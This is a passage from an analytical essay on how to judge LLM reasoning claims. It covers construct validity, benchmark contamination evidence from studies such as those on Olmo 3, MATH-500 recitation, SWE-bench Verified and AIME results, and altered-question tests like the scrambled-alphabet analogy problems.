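*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, develops a general framework of this kind for large language models (LLMs). Researchers assign starting probabilities to different hypotheses about how a system works out its answers, estimate how likely each result would be under each hypothesis given what the task demands, and average over auxiliary factors that affect performance regardless of the capacity being tested. The optimist did this kind of averaging when she allowed for a bad test. For her, the chance that a capable model fails is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, so a model that can't reason is only 1.6 times as likely to fail as one that can. For the sceptic, the chance is 0.18 and the ratio is 5.3.

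Psychologists can do this averaging fairly well for human beings, because they know a lot about attention, motivation and the limits of memory, and have decades of research on how people solve problems. The paper argues that researchers studying language models have only weak grounds for their starting probabilities, and a poor grasp of how a model's answers depend on the format of the question, the way the software cuts text into chunks, or the contents of the training data. It concludes that behaviour does not settle which of the competing hypotheses about a model is right, and that evidence from inside the model distinguishes between them better. The conclusion about behaviour depends on how little researchers know at present. But they can find out how much some of these factors matter, because they can put the same question to a model in a thousand formats, which they could never do with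 a person.

### Three accounts of a valid test

To give anyone a reason to raise their probability for A, researchers have to explain what makes a good test of reasoning. Psychologists have been working on this problem since the 1950s, because they also test for things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such a thing a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of construct validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

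On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the liquid expand. A reasoning test for language models would be valid if models had a reasoning ability and having more of it made them score higher. This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask whether a test "really" measures reasoning. But nobody could certify a test this way without already knowing that at least some models have the ability, which is what the test was meant to establish in the disputed cases.

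Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models because its claim that the construct exists needs very strong evidence. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but he thinks they have not yet shown anything comparable for a broad ability like reasoning. A strict supporter of the account could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring reasoning in language models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because such talk can help people predict what a model will do even if it doesn't refer to a part of the model.

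Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this account to machine learning. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, so researchers should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and weaken the conclusion where the evidence is thin.

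Kane divided the inference from answers to conclusions into steps, which *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) calls scoring, generalisation and extrapolation. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 arithmetic word problems right. The scoring step assumes that the marking was correct. The generalisation step takes the 90% as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of this sort. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this is justified if there are plenty of problems, sampled at random from one population and independent of the model (so it did not train on them). With 200 problems, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The extrapolation step goes from arithmetic problems to something wider, such as doing someone's taxes or being able to reason.

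This division is useful because the regress does not affect every step. A sceptic and an optimist can check the marking and argue about the sampling without first agreeing on whether the model reasons. They can test an extrapolation to tax returns by giving the model some tax returns. The regress arises when they extrapolate to reasoning in general, because no further set of answers constitutes reasoning in general.

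Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues think that people often get this last step wrong because the benchmark's makers never said what the capacity consists of. One of their examples is empathy, which several benchmarks test by checking whether a model can identify that someone is sad and respond in a fitting tone. Psychologists treat recognising someone's emotion, caring about that person and becoming distressed oneself as three different things. A system that calmly helps and one that mirrors the user's panic could get the same score. The researchers propose that each evaluation come with a card stating which theory of the capacity it relies on and which parts of the capacity it leaves out.

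Freiesleben considers the inferential account weaker on this point. It requires people to justify their conclusions but gives them little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need something more, which Freiesleben finds in the oldest account.

### Reasoning as a place in a web

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this web of relations a nomological network. On their account, one explains what reasoning is by stating what should and should not go along with it, and a test of reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores fit that pattern.

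Psychologists already have a well-supported network for human reasoning, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities on three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle level consists of broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a single general factor that helps explain why people who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others. In this theory, reasoning is a weighted combination of several kinds of task, including sequences, logical syllogisms and planning. It should correlate with working memory and, in Freiesleben's example, be largely independent of emotional intelligence.

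He recommends that researchers settle on such a network before they write any questions, then build a test for each narrow task and check it in three ways. The questions should represent the task fairly and should not come from the model's training data. Tests that different people build for the same task should give similar scores. And if somebody wants to use the scores for a practical purpose, such as choosing a model to fill in tax forms, the scores should predict how well models do that job. Next, the researchers combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, do the same for the neighbouring abilities, and compute the correlations across many models. Reasoning scores should rise and fall with working-memory scores but not with emotional-intelligence scores.

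When the correlations are not as predicted, either the tests or the network is at fault, which Freiesleben recognises as Duhem's problem again. He would usually blame the tests first, because developers of language model benchmarks have only recently begun to validate them carefully. But he also allows researchers to change the network, which on this account means changing what they mean by "reasoning".

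The obvious objection is that the network is based on human beings. Much of the dispute is about whether language models' abilities are arranged like ours, so a test that relies on the human arrangement seems to assume an answer. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning tests and very low on working-memory tests, a combination that Freiesleben notes some studies have reported. A sceptic can say that the reasoning score must be spurious because real reasoning needs working memory, while a defender can say that the correlation in humans is irrelevant because a model that writes out its steps doesn't need to hold them in memory. Appealing to the network can't settle this, because they disagree about whether it applies to language models.

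Freiesleben acknowledges that the transfer from people to models is a non-trivial assumption and that the right network for models may turn out to be different. He argues that one has to start somewhere, and that starting from human psychology keeps "reasoning" close to what readers will take it to mean. This is a good reason for using the human network to decide what the word means. When people hear that a model can reason, they expect it to be good at the things that go along with reasoning in a person, and checking the correlations can show that this expectation is wrong. Freiesleben's argument is a weaker reason for treating a match with the human pattern as evidence that a model has the same ability as a person.

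Test scores may also match a theory's predictions for reasons unrelated to the theory. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of scores from a public leaderboard of language models. Earlier researchers had studied such data with the statistical methods psychologists use to find the abilities behind human test results, and had found a dominant factor that looks like general intelligence. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children between five and fifteen because both increase with age. Tests of reasoning and of working memory could therefore correlate across models as the human theory predicts, even if neither measured what its name suggests. Kearns built a statistical model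 that accounts for size separately. It fitted the scores better than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the method computer scientists use.

So Freiesleben's proposal works best where it borrows least from human psychology. If two independent tests of the same narrow task disagree, at least one of them is bad. A test is also bad if its scores are supposed to predict good tax returns and don't. Optimists and sceptics about machine reasoning can both accept these failures as reasons to distrust a test. Passing these checks is a reason to trust the test for narrow tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the tasks add up to reasoning.

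### How benchmark builders defend their tests

On all three accounts, the people who build a test should give some reason for trusting it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. It started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered questions about each paper, such as how it defined what it measured and where its test questions came from.

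Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged that 47.8% of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (32.4%) compared the models with humans, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on the same subject. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In 12.3%, all the questions came from whatever data was easily available.

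The last figure matters because reusing exam questions can limit what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where the setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions is weak evidence of how a model would cope with awkward numbers, even though nobody made a mistake in setting or marking it. Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a particular structured format. A model may fail because the format itself is difficult, so they recommend testing separately whether it can produce the format. The optimist and the sceptic needed this kind of check, because its outcome doesn't depend on whether the model can reason.

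The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A test can also be good even if its paper doesn't discuss validity. But readers then have to judge the test themselves, and their judgment may depend partly on whether they like the results.

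Bean and colleagues also examine in detail GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its makers described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied with treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and they would like to know how much each contributes. GSM8K's makers had addressed the arithmetic by giving their model a calculator.

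### Tests that change what people mean

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) describes a circular process that could settle a dispute too early, whereas Collins's regress keeps it open. Researchers build a benchmark that reflects some theory of a capacity, usually without stating the theory. They treat good scores as evidence of the capacity, and developers then build systems that score well. Over time, people come to understand the capacity as whatever the benchmark measures, so the systems that score well have it by definition.

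He distinguishes this from contamination and from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Goodhart's law assumes that the concept being measured stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it, but in the trap the concept changes too. If "reasoning" gradually came to mean "doing well on reasoning benchmarks", the optimists would win the argument without anyone having answered the sceptics. Researchers would have reached closure, meaning they no longer treated the question as open, but for a poor reason.

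He proposes working out, before building the test, what the capacity requires and which simpler processes might imitate it. A benchmark fails his check if a system without the required mechanism could pass it, or if the benchmark could not identify a system that has it. He applies this check to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own, as animals do. They suggested comparing how many attempts a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and how many hours of speech a machine needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure only how quickly the learner succeeds. A system that had prepared by brute force on similar tasks could match a person without learning from the consequences of its actions. To detect such a system, he would cut off the feedback partway through and see whether performance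 suffers.

That is an improvement, because the two kinds of system should behave differently when the feedback stops. But his method depends heavily on the theory one starts with. If learning is defined as requiring continual correction from the environment, then a model whose internal numbers no longer change after training can't learn, and no test is necessary. Someone who rejects the definition will reject the conclusion. Kalaitzidis replies that such a disagreement is itself a finding, because it shows that people hold different theories of the capacity. It can show that a dispute is partly about words, but it doesn't settle which definition to adopt.

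He also says that people should drop his method if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in really new conditions as well as benchmarks built by his method do. Nobody can judge this yet from his paper, which analyses one proposal and doesn't try out any new benchmark. He also doesn't measure whether researchers' idea of reasoning has shifted towards what benchmarks test. The trap is plausible, and the high share of contested definitions in the review by Bean and colleagues would make it easier to fall into, but he has not shown that the field is in it.

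### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The probability example assumed that "the model can reason" is a clear claim. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to say what claims of this form mean. They use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might have the ability and still make mistakes because the light is poor. He might also sort every vase correctly without the ability, because he has seen them all before with their labels, or because he is sorting them by damage and the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones.

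They believe that machine learning researchers usually assume a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. This assumption allows for poor light but not for Kevin's lucky successes. A model instructed to answer "57" to every question would give the right answer every time it was asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without doing any addition.

Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model can do something if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task. They don't mean that the model has a will. They suggest testing for trying by checking that the output changes when someone changes the task and stays the same when someone changes only irrelevant details. A model that is adding should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24,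 and the same answer if the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model ordered to say "57" fails the first part of this test. If a model answers 56, still answers 56 when the question is reworded, and answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, it is trying to add but getting it wrong.

This helps with some disputed failures. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model's refusal to write an insulting speech doesn't show that it can't write one. Harding and Sharadin would say that it still has the ability but seldom tries. Their procedure is to set a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that were not attempts, and measure how often the rest are right. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as an attempt, so that they can't discard inconvenient failures, and their criterion must allow wrong answers to count. To compare two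 models, Harding and Sharadin would test each in the conditions that suit it best.

They acknowledge that it may be unclear how far one has to reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful, and that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that would lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. They think "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair, in which case researchers would have to look at how the model produces its answers.

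Another difficulty is that their test for trying builds in a view about what counts as a failure. Suppose a model answers 200 logic puzzles. On 100 of them it gives the same answer however the researchers phrase the puzzle, and 95 of those answers are right. On the other 100 its answer changes with irrelevant details such as the names of the characters. By Harding and Sharadin's test, the second hundred are not attempts, so the model succeeds on 95% of its attempts and seems to have the ability. A sceptic would expect a system that can't reason to change its answers when the names change, and would count those hundred puzzles against it. Harding and Sharadin do warn against relying on results when a model tries only on a narrow range of questions, but half of the puzzles is not obviously narrow. If the researchers report both that the model attempted half of the puzzles and that it solved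 95% of those, the two sides can at least agree on what happened and argue about whether the other half should count.

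## Benchmark scores and the contamination argument

When a language model does well on a benchmark, sceptics often reply that it had already seen the questions. They have many high scores to explain. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their models on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Deveci and Ataman expected models to reach 80% on many of these within a year or two, and models have since done so.

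Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Deveci and Ataman write that researchers generally don't know whether saturation comes mainly from better models or from contamination. A benchmark's age doesn't help much in deciding between them. Old questions have had more time to get into training data, but people also design new benchmarks to be hard for the models of the day, so the old ones would saturate first even if no questions had leaked.

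### From the exact question to the general format

Contamination usually happens by accident. Developers train models on text from the web, where benchmark makers publish their questions and other people repost them, sometimes with worked solutions. Developers try to remove the copies before training, mostly by searching for long stretches of matching text.

"Contamination" can mean several things. Suppose a test asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank together if one alone takes three hours and the other six. The training data might contain this exact question, a paraphrase in which two painters need three and six hours to paint a fence, or hundreds of problems of the same type with other numbers. Or the developer might have trained the model for the test's format, on short word problems that end with a single number in a box.

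If a high score comes from exact copies of the test questions, a search of the training data should find them, and the model should do much worse when the numbers in a question are changed. If it comes from paraphrases, a text search will probably miss them, but the model should still do worse on problems with no close match in the data. If it comes from practice on the same type of problem, the model should solve new problems of that type and fail only on other types, but the same would be expected of a pupil who had learnt to solve that type. If it comes from training on the test's format, even less follows, perhaps only that the score would fall if the test asked for answers in a different form. So a sceptic who first alleges copying, and moves to a looser charge after each failed search, will end up with a charge that hardly any score could contradict.

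### Searching an open training set

The looser charges can still be tested if someone spells out their predictions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the main-stage training data and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used software to find the training items closest in content to each benchmark question, then used a language model to classify those items as duplicates or not. An item counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark question.

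They found that at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, appeared word for word in one of the training sets, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. Reworded duplicates were far more common. Every exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Together, the filters developers normally use removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

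The definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another program that does the same. Programmers often write such programs, so it is hard to say whether a model trained on one has seen the test or has learnt some programming.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also measured how duplicates affect scores, much as Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars. They trained Olmo 3 on versions of half of 250 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half it had not trained on. On a different benchmark of detective puzzles, its score stayed at about 28%. They call this pattern shallow generalisation, because the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones. Another experiment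 used a more realistic amount of duplication, with four paraphrases of each question in 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen half than models trained on clean data, although for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse.

This makes the charge of practising the type testable, since a sceptic can now predict that the gains won't extend beyond the benchmark. But the evidence for that prediction is weak. Guessing would score about 24% on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. With MBPP, training on paraphrases also raised the score on a related programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as a debunking. They think the gains on benchmarks are real,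 though contamination accounts for part of them.

### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a broader explanation of high scores. He argues that language models perform approximate retrieval, reconstructing a probable continuation of the prompt, word by word, from patterns in their training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. A model can therefore mix old material into something new, but it isn't guaranteed to reproduce anything perfectly. He contrasts this with "principled reasoning", which would include being able to establish that an answer is correct.

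The claim that a model answers by retrieval is much harder to refute if retrieval can produce new answers as well as repeat old ones, because a correct answer to an unfamiliar question may be a blend of familiar ones. Kambhampati did propose a test, however. GPT-4 had solved about 30% of a set of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. His group then changed the names of the objects and actions, which kept the logic the same but made the text look unlike anything in the training data. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. If GPT-4 had kept its score, that would have counted against approximate retrieval.

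He makes no similar concession about training. He accepts that a model might make better guesses after enough extra training on planning problems, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval and would not show that the model can plan. One could say the same of whatever training enabled a later model to solve the renamed problems. Since language models get all their abilities from training, the theory is testable only if its defenders say in advance which problems a model that only retrieves would still fail. They might choose problems much longer than any in the training data, or theorems that nobody has proved.

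Some simpler versions of the idea are easier to test. Kambhampati describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often each word has followed the previous few. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that rules based on such statistics often describe a model's predictions on simple stories and Wikipedia articles, but acknowledges that leading models go well beyond them. Another version treats an answer as a blend of the training texts most similar to the question. If so, extra training on those texts should improve accuracy, even if none of them is a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried this, accuracy on MuSR barely changed and accuracy on ZebraLogic fell from 37% to 23%.

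That counts against blending texts on similar topics. A defender could reply that the solution has to be similar, not the topic, and that the duplicates helped because theirs was. This may be right, but it needs a measure of similarity between solutions that doesn't depend on whether training on one improves the score on the other. Otherwise any training text that helps will count as similar for that reason alone.

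### Getting a model to recite the test

When a developer keeps the training data secret, researchers can look for traces of the test in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% of the 500 correctly from the partial text alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Neither model completed any question from a set of problems newer than Qwen2.5.

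The newer problems provide the known negative needed for calibration, because Qwen2.5 could not have seen them and the method did not flag them. The method also works regardless of what anyone thinks about Qwen's ability to reason, since even a strong mathematician who could solve the problems could not guess the exact wording of the second half of a question more than half the time.

Wu and colleagues used this result to explain a finding by other researchers. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers, had improved Qwen2.5's performance on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with randomly generated arithmetic, where the model had no answers to remember, and it improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model to retrieve memorised answers. But long sums with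 awkward decimals are a different kind of task from competition problems, so this comparison is less convincing than the recitations.

Models from leading American companies can also reproduce test material from memory. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software faults that models have to fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini produced details of both when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much.

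The benchmark also had faulty tasks, which made the first problem worse. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic checks required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a specific function name. A model that remembered the original fix could pass such a task, even though a skilled programmer would fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included the unstated detail and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

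Benchmark makers can make recitation easier to detect by putting a long random string, known as a canary, in every file. Developers can filter out files that contain the canary, and a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly trained on one of them. But someone who copies a question to a forum probably won't copy the canary too. Testing whether a model can recite the questions or the canary is also much better at showing contamination than at ruling it out, because a model may benefit from having trained on a question that it can't recite.

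### The mathematics exams of 2024 and 2025

Another approach is to give the model questions that nobody had written when its training ended. Researchers can write a new set to match an old benchmark, as they did in 2024 with GSM1k, which was modeled on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K. They can also use an exam that changes every year, usually the AIME, which has 30 questions a year and is a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad.

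*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that used the Tower of Hanoi, reports that models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better. Reasoning models also had a larger lead over ordinary models on the newer exam. Their lead could have grown because the newer questions need more reasoning, or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. The human results suggest that the newer exam was, if anything, easier, which favours the second explanation, but Shojaee and colleagues call contamination only a potential explanation.

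*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model, averaged 40% on questions from 1983 to 2024 and 1% on those from 2025. Several reasoning models dropped by 7% to 30%, with OpenAI's o1 dropping least.

Such a drop can have other causes. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examines a model that scored 58.5% on the older exams and 36.7% on the 2025 one. On the 2025 exam it finished its working on only 11 of the 30 questions, but it got all 11 right. The paper infers that the new questions were harder or less familiar and that the model had not been relying on memorised answers. That doesn't quite follow, since a model that has partly memorised a problem may also finish it sooner. With only 30 questions, the 36.7% also has a margin of error of about 17 points.

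*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used the human results to correct for difficulty. A model whose score would put it in the top tenth of human contestants one year should also be in the top tenth the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for the HMMT, a less famous contest. This makes contamination more likely, because if the 2025 questions were merely harder for models than for people, it is not obvious why that would be true mainly of the more famous contest.

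Even so, this inference from scores assumes that questions easier for people are also easier for models. The recitation test doesn't depend on that assumption. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of each question, could complete 6 of the 30 from 2024 word for word and none of those from 2025. So this model had been trained on at least some of the 2024 exam, and many other models probably had too.

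A new exam may be partly contaminated too. Balunovic and colleagues found that problems similar to 8 of the 2025 AIME questions were already online, although most of the 8 were easy. Models released after the exam may also have been trained on it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) checks for this by using the MATH-500 scores of 90 models to predict their scores on the 2025 AIME. Models released after the exam did slightly better than predicted, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The result does not rule out a modest effect from such training.

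*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tests models on another exam, India's JEE Advanced, and compares their scores on questions from 2019 to 2024 with their scores on questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 questions, while models that anyone can download scored about the same on both sets. The drops could easily be due to chance, since there were only 190 new questions, or to a harder exam. Even if leaked answers caused all of the drop, they would explain only 4 to 5 points of these three models' scores on the older questions.

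### Fodor's case against benchmarks

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores would be weak evidence of general ability even if developers removed every copied question. Companies compete for high scores, so they choose training data, methods and settings that raise them. Similarly, people who practise for an IQ test score higher, but their results become less useful for predicting anything else. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for models, because developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a person can practise for one.

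Fodor also objects to assuming that a task requires the same abilities of a machine as of a person. People need intelligence to play chess well, but chess programs without any general intelligence beat them. FrontierMath's developers wrote that the very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in their benchmark demand deep understanding. Fodor replies that this may be true for people but is an open question for models, particularly because the benchmark marks only the final answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts beat non-experts by a much wider margin on the hardest questions than on the easier ones, whereas models did about equally well on both. He suspects the models were using superficial rules of thumb.

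He cites SciEval as evidence of contamination. On this science benchmark, GPT-4 answered 65% of published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. He adds that even new questions may not be enough, because models can learn the form of a test. He says this raised the GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 points. But the SciEval comparison supports him only if the new questions were no harder than the published ones. And the GPQA results suggest that models answer science questions differently from people, but not necessarily superficially.

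Fresh contests provide the best reply. If high scores came mainly from leaked questions and habits suited to one test, they should collapse on new questions from other sources. Balunovic and colleagues gave models four mathematics contests from 2025, and the best, GPT-5, averaged 91%. On the two contests with human results it beat the top 1% of contestants, who scored 84% and 67%. GPT-5 came out after these contests, so the cleaner evidence is o1, which came out before the 2025 AIME and dropped by only 7%. Balunovic and colleagues also found that models which ranked high in one contest tended to rank high in others, with correlations above 0.8 among three of them. This answers part of Fodor's complaint that scores don't predict anything beyond the benchmark. (Larger models do better at nearly everything, as Kearns pointed out, but a prediction can be useful whatever makes it work.)

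The reply works for contest mathematics, but it doesn't show that a model scoring 91% could manage a budget or run a laboratory, so Fodor is right that scores alone don't establish general ability. He is less convincing in claiming that reasoning models mimic the steps of reasoning without learning the structure of problems. He wrote this in February 2025 and noted that these models were too new for much independent testing. Anyone who still holds this view has to explain how superficial rules of thumb solve difficult problems that nobody had seen before. If any method a model uses to solve them counts as superficial, the claim is as hard to test as the loosest versions of the contamination charge.

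### What secret training data leave open

Erik Arakelyan, who studies language understanding at the University of Copenhagen, told Ananya in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that nobody can prove or disprove contamination unless the company releases its training data. He is right about disproving it, but contamination can sometimes be proved without the data. Qwen's recitations leave no reasonable doubt that it had seen MATH-500, and the three American models had just as clearly seen the SWE-bench Verified tasks they recited. A company can also admit contamination, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-4's training data included parts of the benchmarks BIG-bench and DROP.

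Measuring how much contamination raised a score is much harder. Spiesberger and colleagues could train one copy of a small model with duplicates and one without, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-5.2. Open training data don't remove every doubt either, since the search of Olmo 3's data covered only 1% of the main training text.

Outsiders also cannot check a company's assurance that there was no contamination. Fodor gives two examples involving o3. OpenAI had helped to fund FrontierMath and had at least some of its solutions, but it is unclear what part the solutions played in developing o3. OpenAI also announced high scores on programming contests, and said the questions were newer than the model's training data and a manual search had found no leaks. Fodor thinks the scores could still have benefited if the company used the contests to choose between versions of the model.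 Whether people believe OpenAI depends largely on their opinion of the company, as Collins's physicists relied on their opinion of each other's laboratories.

Testing a model on new questions avoids much of this problem, because a company can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. Balunovic and colleagues test models within hours or days of a contest, which leaves little time to update a model with the answers. This guards against exact copies of the questions in the training data, and against most paraphrases if the organisers have checked that their problems are original. It can't exclude practice on similar problems, but neither can an exam for people, and teachers don't usually regard such practice as cheating.

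## Altered test questions: the disputes over analogy and theory of mind

Early in the twentieth century, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him to add seven and five, Hans tapped a hoof twelve times. He also did this for strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission that investigated him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questions that nobody present could answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, but in these tests he was nearly always wrong. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when it reached the right number. By making these movements on purpose, he could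 start and stop the tapping without asking anything.

The whispered numbers were a good test because they made the task no harder for a horse that could add. Hans also did badly when Pfungst put blinkers on him and he couldn't see the questioner, but a defender might have said that the blinkers upset him. Nobody could say that about the whispering, since Hans couldn't tell whether the people around him knew the sum.

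Researchers try something similar on language models with altered questions, versions of a test question that a model with the capacity could still answer but a model relying on memory or a shortcut could not. The alteration is supposed to remove familiarity with the type of question, which a new exam can leave intact. But most alterations also change what a model must do to answer the question.

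### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles letter-string problems such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. The problems used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. In the harder problems the second string also looked different from the first, for example with every letter doubled or the order reversed. The odds of a right answer were 1.76 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students, and GPT-3 tended to struggle with the same types of problem (a correlation of 0.7). It also matched or beat people on most of the other analogy tests in the study, including number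 grids the researchers had invented. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training.

Several web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3's training data might have included similar ones. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, therefore put a scrambled alphabet at the start of each question. The alphabet began with x y l k w b f z t n and ended with o p d i c s e.

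In this alphabet, n comes straight after t, and s comes straight after c. So if b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s. Hodel and West also made the problems harder by using letters two places apart instead of neighbours.

With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. It did about as well as before at sorting letters and removing repeated ones, which don't require a new letter from the alphabet. Webb had seen the GPT-3 results early and expected people to find the new problems much harder too. But 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on them as on the originals. Hodel and West used the students' results only to check that the problems were fair, which is a form of calibration. They denied that a comparison with people could show whether GPT-3 reasons, since adults would also outscore children, and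 children can reason.

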